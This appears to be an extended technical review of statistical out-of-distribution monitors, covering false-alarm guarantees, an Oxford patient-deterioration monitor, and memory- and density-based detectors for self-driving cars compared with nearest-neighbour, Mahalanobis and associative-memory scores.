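Even with independent frames, the 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. Bates and colleagues use a known result to describe the spread. If an engineer flags frames with p-values up to t, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (m + 1)t rounded down.

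For m = 1,000 and t = 0.01, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3% across calibration sets, and about 7% of sets give a rate above 1.5%. The rate varies more, relative to its mean, for the smallest possible p-value, which is enough by itself to trigger an alarm. Its average rate is 0.1%, but one calibration set in seven gives more than 0.2%. The relative error shrinks with the square root of mt, so strict targets need large calibration sets.

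Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises each p-value enough that all of them are valid at once for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration frames, one version of it raises 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046. In the six-frame window, an alarm would then usually require three extreme frames instead of one. This makes the monitor slower to react to a real change, but it restores some of the protection against single frames that was lost by using the harmonic mean. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate at every threshold on the raw score, so the engineer of a density monitor could also use it to bound the false-positive rate at α = 0.92.

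### How much dependence the harmonic mean survives

The p-values are partly dependent because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that this alone can invalidate Fisher's method. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a test with a 5% target raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. But sharing a calibration set creates a correlation of only 1/(m + 2) between any two p-values, which is negligible for six frames and 1,000 calibration points, so the dependence between the frames themselves is what matters.

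Wilson's 2019 paper presented the harmonic mean as robust to dependence. In a letter the same year, Jelle Goeman, Jonathan Rosenblatt and Thomas Nichols objected with a model of mildly correlated tests (a correlation parameter of 0.2) in which a test with a 5% target had an error rate of 9%. Wilson (2019), in *Trade-offs in Model Averaging Using Multilevel Tests*, accepted the figure and called the limitation important, but denied that it showed an error in the method. His defence is that the harmonic mean becomes reliable again as the target shrinks, provided that

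Pr(pⱼ < x | pᵢ < x) → 0 as x → 0.

The condition requires that the more extreme one p-value is, the less likely another is to be equally extreme. The critics' model appears to meet this condition, and in Wilson's simulations the error rate approached the target as the target became small.

Video probably doesn't meet this condition, because when one frame is stranger than everything in the calibration set, the next usually is too. So Wilson's reply doesn't establish the guarantee for the car. The example of exact copies shows that strong dependence can be harmless, but real frames are neither exact copies nor independent.

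For a short window, however, the possible damage from dependence is small. A harmonic mean is never below the smallest value in it, so it can fall below 0.0094 only if at least one of the six p-values does. The chance of that is at most 6 × 0.0094, or 5.6%, whatever the dependence. In 2020, Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang proved that multiplying the harmonic mean of n p-values by e log n makes it valid under any dependence (for n above 2), which lowers the limit here to 4.6%. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* shows that worst-case thresholds of this kind are closest to Wilson's for averages dominated by the smallest p-values. Bonferroni's rule is the extreme case, since it uses only the smallest p-value, and it needs no assumption about dependence.

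An engineer who wants the guarantee to hold as stated could therefore divide ε by about five, or use Bonferroni's rule and accept that it misses windows like the middle one in the table, where every frame is rather strange but none is extreme. Simes's rule detects both kinds of window. Wilson suggests it as an alternative and found it robust in the critics' model, although it too can fail under some forms of dependence. None of these changes would fix the first premise, since they all assume the p-values are valid.

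### From a window to a journey

Even if every premise holds, the guarantee covers only one window at a time, so at ε = 0.01 it allows 720 false window alarms an hour. These alarms would overlap, because one strange frame stays in the window for six steps, but even in groups of six they would make 120 separate alarms an hour.

The size of the calibration set limits how strict the target can be. With 1,000 frames, no combined p-value can be below 1/1,001. At a target of 0.1%, the critical value is 0.00099, slightly below that minimum, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. A target just above 0.1% still allows about 72 false window alarms an hour. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during the hour to at most 1%, by dividing that 1% among the windows, would take more than 7.2 million calibration frames.

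The guarantee can also be misread because the abbreviation FDR has two meanings. Yang and colleagues use it for the *false detection rate*, the share of normal windows that raise an alarm, and call ε a bound on this rate. Bates and colleagues use it for the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. If a car meets one unfamiliar scene in ten hours and its monitor flags 1% of normal windows, nearly all of its alarms are false, even though its false detection rate is only 1%.

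Some monitors do control false alarms over a whole deployment. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, describe one for robots that repeat a task, such as an aircraft taxiing down a runway. After each episode, a small network is given one recording from the new episode and one from the older data, and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the prediction has a 50% chance of being correct. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 1.46 after a correct prediction or 0.54 after a wrong one. The two factors average 1, so without a shift the expected value stays at 1. Such a process is called a *martingale*. By Doob's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C. If the monitor raises an alarm at C = 100, the probability of a false alarm is therefore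 at most 1%, however long the robot operates.

A car's owner would want this kind of bound, and it treats whole episodes, rather than frames, as exchangeable. But even if every guess is correct, getting from 1 to 100 takes 13 episodes. Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes, such as a camera that slowly degrades. They say it should not trigger interventions within an episode, so it would not help with a cyclist who appears one second into a run.

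### Missed detections

None of these guarantees covers missed detections. A monitor that gave each frame a random score would have valid p-values, but it would detect a cyclist no more often than it raised false alarms. To detect unfamiliar scenes more often than that, the monitor needs a score that separates them from normal ones. Lowering ε reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely.

No useful test can guarantee to detect every unfamiliar distribution, because such a distribution can be arbitrarily close to the familiar one. Luo and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, no useful test can bound the time to detection for every possible shift.

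*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) counts a set of environments as OOD only if the robot's average cost there, such as its rate of failed grasps, is higher than in training. The robot is first trained in a way that gives upper and lower limits on its expected cost in familiar environments. The detector then compares the costs in new environments with those limits and outputs "OOD", "within distribution" or, when there is too little evidence, "unknown". Allowing "unknown" makes it possible to bound the rates of both false alarms and missed detections. Changes that don't affect the task, such as new lighting that doesn't impair a drone's flight, don't trigger the detector.

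The robot has to attempt the task in the new environments before anyone can measure how well it performs there. In the experiments, a handful of attempts was enough. This is acceptable for a gripper that might drop a cup, but an emergency braking system would have to fail several times, possibly hitting cyclists, before the problem could be detected.

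## Results on hospital patients and self-driving cars

Engineers at Oxford used kernel density estimates to monitor hospital patients years before anyone tried the method on video from a car. Their system raises an alarm when a patient's vital signs no longer resemble those of stable patients. It follows nearly the same steps as the car monitor, though it has no neural network to protect.

### The Oxford patient monitor

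*Novelty Detection for Identifying Deterioration in Emergency Department Patients* (Clifton, Wong and colleagues, 2011) used about 2.3 million readings of heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, taken over more than 3,000 hours of monitoring acutely ill patients. K-means clustering reduced the readings to 400 kernel centres, each the average of a cluster. Averaging does no harm here because the average of several heart rates is a possible heart rate.

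Wong (2011), in *Identifying Vital Sign Abnormality in Acutely-Ill Patients*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on the same system, explains where the number 400 came from. The engineers made 500 clusters, then discarded the 100 whose centres lay farthest from the average patient, as a crude way to remove abnormal readings from the training data. They discarded a fifth of the clusters on the grounds that about a fifth of the readings from such patients are abnormal.

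The score is log(f_max / f(x)), where f(x) is the estimated density at x and f_max is its highest value. An alarm requires a score above 3, meaning the density is below about a twentieth of its peak. If the other vital signs are average, a heart rate above 143 or below 25 beats per minute puts the score above 3. The score must also stay above the threshold for four of the last five minutes. This window rule is similar to the car monitor's but much slower.

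Clifton and colleagues tested the system on recordings from 472 adults in the emergency department of the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. The researchers could not label 1,708 hours of vital signs by hand, so they looked for moments when staff had escalated a patient's care. Two clinicians read the notes and picked out the escalations that should have involved abnormal vital signs, and a third settled disagreements. This gave 34 patients with events. Another 217 patients, whose care was never escalated, counted as normal. An event patient counted as a true positive if the alarm sounded in the period (up to an hour) before the first event, and a normal patient counted as a false positive if the alarm sounded at least once.

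The original model had 20 true positives and 34 false positives. Clifton and colleagues then rescaled the vital signs to suit the emergency department's patients, without changing the kernel centres. True positives rose to 33 and false positives to 66. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data instead of estimating a density, detected nearly as many events as the rescaled model, with 58 false positives.

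Rescaling reportedly detected almost every event but raised false alarms for 30% of normal patients. Two of these numbers are doubtful. In Wong's account, only 29 of the event patients had usable recordings, so a model could not have detected 33 of them. *A Large-Scale Clinical Validation of an Integrated Monitoring System* (Clifton, Wong and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up on the same hospital's data, also gives 29 as the maximum. The 33 may count escalations rather than patients, since some patients had several.

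Both papers give 34 false positives for the original model, but Wong's table has 44 patients with alarms and 173 without, which add up to the required 217. If 44 is right, rescaling raised the false positives by half rather than doubling them.

### Weighted centres and a hand-adjusted scale

Wong also noticed that the density estimate wrongly gave every centre the same influence, even though the 400 clusters ranged from 539 to 4,538 readings. Weighting each centre by the size of its cluster, as the car monitor does, corrects this. In a test with 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and 50 centres, the weighted estimate was about ten times closer to the true distribution than the unweighted one, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

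On patients the improvement was much smaller. The table gives Wong's results for alarms in a short window around the first escalation.

| Model | Events detected, of 29 | Normal patients with alarms, of 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12 | 44 |
| Cluster-size weights, 100 smallest clusters removed | 14 | 36 |
| Cluster-size weights, 100 farthest clusters removed | 15 | 46 |
| One-class support vector machine | 17 | 58 |
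| Equal weights, rescaled | 20 | 66 |

Removing the smallest clusters and weighting the rest gave two more detections and eight fewer false positives than equal weights. This is encouraging, but two patients out of 29 could easily be chance, and if equal weights actually gave 34 false positives rather than 44, the reduction in false positives disappears. The weighted models also had narrower kernels and a higher threshold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The support vector machine had a different advantage, because Wong tuned it on labelled abnormal readings from a hospital in Pittsburgh, while the density models got their thresholds from a rule of thumb about three standard deviations.

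The last row is almost certainly the "local" model of the 2011 paper, since it has the same 66 false positives. That model was less local than its name suggests. Wong took the mean and spread of blood oxygen from the emergency patients, but for low blood pressure he replaced the original standard deviation of 16.54 with 12, although the local value was 19.79. He chose a smaller divisor to make low blood pressure look more extreme, because the earlier models had missed patients with abnormal blood pressure. He acknowledges that he gives no scientific justification for the changes. He made them after seeing which test patients the models had missed, so the 20 detections are a hint of what retraining could do and not a fair test.

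Most of the misses came from the choice of inputs and training data, not from the kernels. The model used the average of systolic and diastolic pressure, the upper and lower values in a blood pressure reading. In one patient the systolic pressure swung between 208, which may need immediate treatment, and 148, which is only slightly high, while the average moved only from 130 to 120. Averaging had removed information that no density estimate could recover. The model was also poor at flagging low oxygen, because its training patients had been so ill that low levels seemed fairly ordinary. A tenth of the training readings were at or below 88%, whereas in the emergency department the lowest tenth were at or below 93%.

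The monitor's best result was its low rate of false alerts. In British hospitals, nurses use charts to score each abnormal vital sign. When Wong applied the chart continuously, it detected 24 of the 29 events but raised alarms for 168 of the 217 normal patients. Requiring four abnormal minutes out of five cut the chart's false alerts from 0.97 to 0.57 per bed per hour, but it eliminated alarms for only 25 of those 168 patients and missed five of the events detected before. This is expected of a window rule when errors come in long stretches. With the same rule, the equal-weight density model raised about 0.055 false alerts per bed per hour, or roughly one an hour on a ward of 20 beds.

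The score later went on sale in a product called Visensia. NICE's *Visensia for early detection of deteriorating vital signs in adults in hospital* (2015), a briefing from the body that advises the health service in England, reports one before-and-after study. Patients monitored with Visensia spent less time unstable and had fewer serious, persistent episodes, although changes in how staff managed patients may have contributed. According to NICE's *Technology overview*, users cannot change the alert threshold of 3. The fixed threshold makes the choice of scale more important, since the errors in Oxford changed substantially when Wong adjusted two of the vital signs.

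### Rain, night, fog and cyclists in 2022

Yang and colleagues tested the density monitor on 26 normal runs of the braking system and on runs with four kinds of change. One version used 145 stored training examples and the other used 36. Both versions ran on a single graphics card and processed images as fast as the camera produced them.

The ranges in the table cover the two window rules, five flags in five frames and five in ten. Delays are in frames.

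| Change | Runs | Missed, 145 memories | Average delay | Missed, 36 memories | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 74 | 2 | 0.04–0.42 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Night | 27 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15–1.89 |
| Fog | 27 | 0 | 5–10 | 0 | 9–11.15 |
| Cyclist ahead | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0–0.96 |

With a quarter of the stored training examples, the detector did almost as well as with all of them and took less than a third of the time, but it raised one more false alarm and missed two more cyclists.

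The near-zero average delay in the rain runs is less impressive than it sounds. The rain grew gradually, and Yang and colleagues counted a frame as OOD only above a precipitation level of 20, although the training images stop at 10. The monitor could therefore start flagging frames between the two levels, before they counted as OOD. In the fog runs, fog was present from the first frame. With 145 memories, the average delays were exactly 5 and 10 frames, the lengths of the two windows, so the monitor apparently raised the alarm as soon as it had a full window. The fog was supposed to thicken gradually, so even its faintest stage was enough to trigger the alarm.

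If the researchers counted delays the same way for cyclists, the delay of zero is odd. They counted from step 20, so under the five-of-five rule the monitor must have flagged every frame from step 16 on, before a person could see the cyclist. It was probably reacting to the missing car, in which case the result is weak evidence that it can detect a cyclist on a road that otherwise looks normal.

Yang and colleagues don't report how much time was left before each collision, and the alarm was not connected to the brakes, so the test doesn't show how many of the 27 crashes the car could have avoided.

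The researchers chose the reported settings by trying a range of them on the rain runs themselves, which makes the rain results look better than they should. The night, fog and cyclist tests are fairer, because the researchers reused the same settings without further tuning. Even there, 27 detections in 27 runs is not strong evidence of a low miss rate. A monitor that missed one run in ten would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 27, and the runs are more alike than 27 real encounters with cyclists would be.

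### Painted lines on the road

Another test used an attack on a different driving network, in which lines painted on the road at a right-hand bend lead the car into a fence. Yang and colleagues had 105 runs of this attack, some of which ended in a crash, and checked whether the alarm came before the crash.

They report a "true prediction rate", the share of crashes that an alarm preceded, and a "false prediction rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of harmless runs with an alarm. It is the share of alarms after which no crash happened:

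false prediction rate = (runs with an alarm but no crash) / (runs with an alarm)

With the best settings, the monitor predicted every crash, and its false prediction rate was between 7.2% and 12.3%. The average warning was 5 frames at some settings and about 15 at others, which is a quarter to three quarters of a second if this camera also ran at 20 frames per second.

The article reports 69 crashes, but its percentages fit 64, the number in the 2024 article. With 64 crashes, the rate of 7.2% is 5 wrong predictions out of 69 alarms, so 69 may be the number of alarms, mistakenly reported as the number of crashes.

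All 105 runs had painted lines, which the training data didn't contain, so every alarm correctly detected something unfamiliar. A monitor that raised 69 alarms therefore missed 36 runs, a third of the total, as an OOD detector, but it was nearly perfect as a crash predictor. It predicted crashes so well because the researchers swept the threshold α and chose the value that best separated crashes from safe passages, which gave them the level of unfamiliarity at which this particular car tends to fail. That value was between 0.05 and 0.25, compared with 0.78 or 0.92 for the braking system. An engineer with no crashes to learn from could not have found it.

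This test also had no runs without painted lines. An alarm that was always on would also have predicted every crash, with a false prediction rate of 39%.

### Crash prediction from laser scans

Only the LiDAR test used a real vehicle, the small racing car on its L-shaped track. The memories came from simulated scans, in which walls never reflect the laser away from the sensor. Real walls sometimes did, and the car sometimes crashed. Nobody had labelled which scans contained reflections, so Yang and colleagues again tested whether alarms came before crashes.

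At the setting that caught the most crashes, the monitor predicted 46 of 56 (82.1%), an average of 9.8 time steps ahead. Of its 66 alarms, 15 were wrong, a false prediction rate of 22.7%. Five of the other ten crashes had no alarm. The remaining five appear in neither the predicted nor the missed column, possibly because their alarms came too late to count.

The 2022 article doesn't give the number of runs without a crash, which is needed to calculate how often the monitor would raise an alarm when the driver was in no danger. If the runs were the same 236 that Yang and colleagues used in 2024, about 180 ended safely, and the 15 alarms among them give a rate of 8%. This is much lower than 22.7% because most runs ended safely.

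These results are clearly worse than those from the simulator, partly because the question is harder. A car can get through a strange reflection unharmed, and it can crash for other reasons. These results are also the best from a sweep.

### Nearest-memory distance against two autoencoders

In 2024 Yang and colleagues compared the nearest-memory version with two older detectors, both built on variational autoencoders. The detector of Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos (called VAE below) compresses a new image, rebuilds it, and measures the error, which should be larger for scenes unlike those in the training data. The detector of Vijaya Kumar Sundar and colleagues (β-VAE) measures only how far the compressed code departs from a standard bell-shaped distribution.

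All three learned from the same training and calibration runs. The table gives the AUROC, with the number of missed runs in brackets. Yang and colleagues report no AUROC for cyclists.

| Change | Runs | Nearest memory | VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 74 | 0.972 (0) | 0.891 (0) | 0.480 (74) |
| Night | 27 | 0.975 (0) | 0.964 (0) | 0.975 (0) |
| Fog | 27 | 0.997 (0) | 0.955 (0) | 0.291 (27) |
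| Snow | 27 | 1.000 (0) | 0.990 (0) | 0.992 (27) |
| Cyclist ahead | 27 | (0) | (0) | (27) |

The memory method ranked first or tied for first in every row, with a real but modest lead over the VAE. Neither detector missed a run, but the VAE raised false alarms in 2 of the 26 normal runs, while the memory method raised none. This comparison is a little unfair because Yang and colleagues let a single flagged frame trigger the VAE's alarm, while their own method judged six frames together. Applying the VAE to a window of frames might have removed its false alarms too.

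The β-VAE failed for different reasons in fog and snow. Its AUROC of 0.291 in fog means that it usually scored foggy scenes as more normal than clear ones, which no threshold can fix. In snow it ranked the scenes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, but still missed all 27 runs because the threshold, which the researchers had set on validation data to limit false alarms, was in the wrong place.

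The memories have a clearer advantage in speed. Checking a frame took 19 ms with 141 memories, 56 ms with the VAE and 107 ms with the β-VAE, so neither autoencoder could process 20 frames per second on that hardware. Training an autoencoder took about three hours, while choosing the memories took ten minutes.

The results on delay were mixed. The memory method was quicker than the VAE in fog (0.07 frames compared with 6.41) and on cyclists (0 compared with 0.85). In snow it was slower, at 6 frames compared with 1.29, because it needs a complete window before it can raise an alarm. The difference is about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 metres. The fog figure can't be compared with the 2022 delays, because a six-frame window can't fill in 0.07 frames. The researchers must have started measuring the delay later than the first frame this time.

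With painted lines all three detectors flagged all 105 runs and warned of all 64 crashes. The β-VAE gave the longest average warning, 69 frames, followed by the memory method with 60 and the VAE with 21. The density monitor of 2022 had managed 16 at most, but the comparison means little. The 2024 monitor allowed false alarms in 5% or 7% of windows, where the weather tests allowed 1%, and it raised an alarm in every run. By the 2022 measure, 39% of its crash predictions were wrong. (It also stored far fewer memories, 69 and 26 where the 2022 version had 243 and 114 at the same covering distances. The number of memories is evidently not always as stable as it was on the braking data.)

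Long warnings were even more misleading on the laser scans. The table gives the published percentages for both years as counts. The 2024 article mentions 55 crashes, but its percentages again match a total of 56. The counts for the 2024 detectors are out of 236 runs, and n is the window length.

| Detector | Crashes predicted, of 56 | Alarms without a crash | False prediction rate | Average warning, steps |
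|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, 2022 | 46 | 15 | 22.7% | 9.8 |
| Nearest memory, n = 20 | 42 | 10 | 17.5% | 13.7 |
| Nearest memory, n = 10, d = 0.2 | 48 | 27 | 35.5% | 22.7 |
| Nearest memory, n = 10, d = 0.3 | 51 | 35 | 40.7% | 24.5 |
| VAE | 48 | 173 | 77.2% | 120 |
| β-VAE | 55 | 178 | 76.4% | 130 |

The β-VAE predicted the most crashes, 130 steps ahead on average, but it flagged 233 of the 236 runs. The VAE flagged 224. Since 76% of the runs ended safely, a detector that flagged every run would have had a false prediction rate of 76%, the same as these two. They may have been reacting to the difference between simulated and real scans, which was present from the start of every run. The memory method mostly did not react to that difference and still predicted between three quarters and nine tenths of the crashes. This is the strongest result in either article, because it comes from a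 real sensor and the gap between the detectors is too wide to be due to chance.

However, the two autoencoder detectors that the method beat date from 2020. Yang and colleagues discuss several later detectors but don't test them. One is CODiT, which some of the same researchers built for video and which also bounds its false alarms. They also don't try features from a large pretrained network, which an engineer today would probably consider before either SSIM or an autoencoder.

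### Density or distance?

Neither article tests the density score and the distance score on the same memories, so the results can't show what effect dropping the density estimate had. Both versions made too few mistakes on the braking runs for a useful comparison. In heavy rain, the 2022 version missed between zero and two of 74 runs, and the 2024 version missed none.

The density score is competitive with the distance score on the laser scans, where there is more room for a difference. It predicted four more crashes than the most cautious distance setting, with five more alarms that no crash followed. Going from 46 to 48 predicted crashes with the distance score added 12 more such alarms. But the density monitor used a window of 40 scans, while the distance monitor used 10 or 20, and the density monitor's warnings were shorter. The memories also differed, because the 2024 method had to set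 aside 10 of its 18 simulated runs for calibration. Any of these differences could account for a gap of a few runs.

Comparing the distance and density scores directly would require no new driving, because the monitor already computes the distance from each frame to the memories. Both scores could be computed from the same recordings, using the same window rule and thresholds set on the same normal runs. The density would have to use more than one neighbouring memory, and the runs would have to include some familiar but rare scenes, because otherwise the two scores would hardly differ.

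## Comparison with other density and distance detectors

The same formula produces the density score, the nearest-memory distance and several rival detectors. They differ in the number of stored points and the width of the kernels.

### From the nearest neighbour to the class average

Put a Gaussian kernel on each of r memories, give them equal weights, and rescale the logarithm of the density to

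s(x) = −2h² log f(x).

This ranks inputs exactly as the density does, with high values for unusual ones. The sum inside f(x) is at least as large as its largest term and at most r times that term, so

D² ≤ s(x) ≤ D² + 2h² log r,

where D is the distance to the nearest memory. With 145 memories and h = 0.02, the two limits are only 0.004 apart. Two frames at 0.10 and 0.12 from their nearest memories have squared distances of 0.0100 and 0.0144, so the density has to rank them in the same order as the distance does. At h = 0.22 the limits are 0.48 apart, and the more distant memories can reverse the order. (Unequal weights add a term that also shrinks with h², so in a narrow kernel the cluster sizes stop mattering.)

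A very wide kernel does the opposite. For large h, each Gaussian is close to 1 − D²/(2h²), and the density depends only on the weighted average of the squared distances. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance between feature vectors,

Σ wⱼ ‖x − mⱼ‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + V,

where μ is the weighted average of the memories and V is their spread around it. V is the same for every input, so the detector now ranks inputs by their distance from a single average point. For the Epanechnikov kernel this is exact as soon as every memory lies within h of the input.

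If two stored examples lie at −1 and 1, a kernel width of h = 0.3 gives a density of 0.50 at each example and 0.004 at 0, midway between them. With h = 3, the density is 0.90 at the examples and 0.95 at 0, so the empty middle is scored as more familiar than the examples themselves. A single wide kernel summarises one compact cluster reasonably well but summarises two badly. Detectors for classifiers therefore usually keep one centre per class, on the assumption that each class is compact.

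### Hopfield energy is a log density

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers one of them from a damaged copy, by changing the copy step by step so as to lower a quantity called the *energy*. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, write the energy of the modern version as

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ exp( −(β/2) ‖x − ξᵢ‖² ),

where the ξᵢ are the stored patterns and β sets how sharply the network distinguishes them. If β = 1/h², every term is a Gaussian kernel and E(x) is half of s(x), apart from a constant. *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Thermal Dense Associative Memory* (2026) gives the same identity. A detector that thresholds this energy is a kernel density estimate under another name.

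Many papers use inner products instead of distances. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026), for example, uses the energy ½‖x‖² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β x·ξᵢ), plus a constant. Expanding the square in the first formula shows that the two versions agree only if all the stored patterns have the same length. Otherwise, the inner-product version multiplies each kernel by an extra factor of exp(β‖ξᵢ‖²/2). With h = 0.1, a pattern of length 1.1 would count about 36,000 times as much as one of length 1. The lengths would act like cluster sizes, although they have nothing to do with how many examples a pattern represents. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 removes the problem.

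Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a detector from the energy. Their simplified version stores one pattern per class, the average of that class's training features in the classifier's penultimate layer (the numbers from which the classifier computes its output). According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.she*, the score is the inner product of the new feature vector with the average for the predicted class. A low score marks an input as OOD. The score is again the wide-kernel limit, because (1/β) times the log of the average of exp(β x·ξᵢ) approaches x·μ as β goes to zero.

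The simplification hurts performance less than one might expect. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with ImageNet as the training set, this score had an FPR95 of 44.7%, compared with 54.0% for a search through the features of all 1.28 million training images. But it did much worse on photographs of textures, missing 45.1% of them, while the search missed 11.8%. Doubling the length of a feature vector doubles its score, which helps only if familiar images tend to have longer features, as they do in some networks but not others.

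*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) points out that every kernel in the density estimation literature gives its own energy function. Hoover and colleagues worked out the Epanechnikov case, which is the memory monitor's density with equal weights and h = √(2/β). They proved that this energy can have a minimum at every stored pattern and more minima where the kernels overlap. For example, with memories at 0 and 1 and h = 0.8, the kernels sum to 1 at each memory and 1.22 halfway between them.

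The extra minima are useful to Hoover and colleagues, who want a network that produces new patterns, but they would be a defect in a monitor. A frame halfway between two memories, and close to neither, could score as more familiar than the memories themselves. This can't happen with k = 1, where the score depends on only one distance.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

A kernel density estimate fixes a radius and asks how many examples lie within it. A nearest-neighbour detector fixes the number of examples and asks how large the radius has to be. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every penultimate feature vector to length 1 and use the distance from the new vector z to its k-th nearest training vector:

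r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The scaling is essential. Without it, the detector missed about 99% of unfamiliar images.

The method doesn't assume that the data's distribution has any particular shape, but it stores all the training vectors and compares each new input with every one of them. For ImageNet and ResNet-50, that takes about 20 GiB of storage and 2.6 billion multiplications for each new image.

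The choice of k controls how much frequency matters. With k = 1, one similar training example is enough for an input to count as familiar. With k = 50, a level crossing that appears in only eight training frames gets a large distance, because its 50th neighbour must be a different kind of scene. Cluster sizes penalise rare scenes in the same way in the memory monitor.

The penalty is weaker when the features vary in many ways, because a large difference in frequency then produces only a small difference in distance. The density near z is roughly proportional to k/r_k^m, where m is the number of ways the features vary. If one region is 90 times sparser than another, its distances are longer by a factor of 90^(1/m), which is 4.5 for m = 3 but only 1.09 for m = 50.

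Sun and colleagues also tried the average distance to the k nearest examples, which is closer to a sum of kernels. It performed about as well as the k-th distance alone.

The best-known result for nearest-neighbour detectors is an FPR95 24.77 percentage points lower than that of SSD+, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance (38.47% against 63.24%, a relative reduction of 39%). This result is now mostly of historical interest. A 2025 Mahalanobis variant has an FPR95 of 45.0% on the same network, which cuts the nearest-neighbour lead to under 7 points, and another kernel method outperforms both.

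Their test of a smaller stored set has lasted better. Keeping a random 1% of the training vectors, about 13 per class, and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 raised the FPR95 only from 38.47% to 39.18%. With a conventionally trained network, the smaller set lowered it slightly, from 54.68% to 54.32%. With the smaller set, the search added no measurable time to the 7 milliseconds the network needed.

Medoids and covering steps can be worth the effort when some kinds of image are rare. ImageNet has roughly the same number of images in every class, so a random sample will include every class. But a random 1% of the 4,488 braking images would be 45 frames, and it would leave out all eight level-crossing frames 92% of the time. The covering step always stores one of those eight at first.

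### Scores that compare neighbourhoods

Suppose the training frames from city streets lie about 0.05 from their neighbours, and the more varied frames from country roads lie about 0.3 apart. A fixed distance threshold treats a new frame 0.3 from the nearest city frames the same as one 0.3 from the nearest country frames, although only the first is unusual.

The local outlier factor (LOF) distinguishes them by comparing densities:

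LOF(x) = average of ρ(o)/ρ(x) over the k nearest examples o,

where ρ is one divided by the average distance to an example's own k nearest neighbours. (The full definition also sets a lower limit on very short distances.) The score is about 6 for the city frame and 1 for the country one. The detector has to store every training example and its ρ, and it searches for neighbours in the same way as Sun and colleagues' method. The approach assumes that sparse regions of the training data are as trustworthy as crowded ones.

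With the same features from a network trained on CIFAR-10, LOF had an FPR95 of 40.1% and the plain k-th neighbour distance had 11.1%. Their AUROCs were closer, at 0.935 and 0.979. Each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images, so perhaps LOF had little uneven sampling to correct, and dividing by the local density could then only add noise. Qin and colleagues combined weighted kernels with a local comparison, and this local score did well on the data streams they tested.

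Adding such a comparison to the memory monitor would require the number of frames in each cluster, because the spacing of the memories doesn't reflect most of the density differences that LOF measures. The covering step leaves memories about d apart in any well-filled region, whether it had a hundred frames or a thousand.

PatchCore, the factory-inspection method, scores an image by the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest stored patch:

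S(x) = max over patches p of min over stored patches q of ‖p − q‖.

To shrink the stored set, the method repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen, as Cruz Cortés and Scott do with kernel centres. It then raises the score if the nearest stored patch is itself isolated, which restores a little of the frequency information lost in selection. For 145 stored street scenes with 256 patches each, keeping 1% of the patches would reduce the comparisons per frame from 9.5 million to about 95,000. Like other patch-based scores, it is good at finding small objects, but it ignores how the patches are arranged, so it can fail to flag a strange combination of familiar patches.

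### One Gaussian per class

The Mahalanobis detector replaces the many round kernels with a few stretched ones. It stores the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes, and computes

M(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

If each class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is twice the negative log density of that class, plus a constant. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where the training features vary a lot. If the training features vary a lot with the weather, for example, a change in the weather adds little to the distance, whereas a kernel with the same width in every direction would not shrink that difference.

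For ImageNet and 2,048 features, the detector stores about 6 million numbers (25 MB) and needs about as many multiplications per image, some 400 times fewer than the full neighbour search. But Sun and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per image for it, including the network, and 10 for their own method, so speed depends heavily on the implementation.

The assumption that all classes are Gaussian with the same covariance often fails. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed where it goes wrong. In a thousand dimensions, the lengths of vectors from one Gaussian should hardly vary, but in many networks the actual lengths vary widely both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors get low scores whether or not they are familiar. Pictures of a single colour often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the detector can accept an entirely black image.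 (For a car, that could mean a failed camera.)

They fix this by scaling all feature vectors to length 1 before computing the averages and the covariance. With one network, the original detector failed 14 of 17 tests on synthetic noise images, and the corrected one failed none. The table gives the average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark.

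| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| k-th neighbour | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 34.9% |

The relative version subtracts the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the data, to remove whatever is unusual about an input regardless of class. Scaling improved the plain version for 41 of the 44 networks. The neighbour search already used scaled features, so its poor result has some other cause, most likely the covariance matrix.

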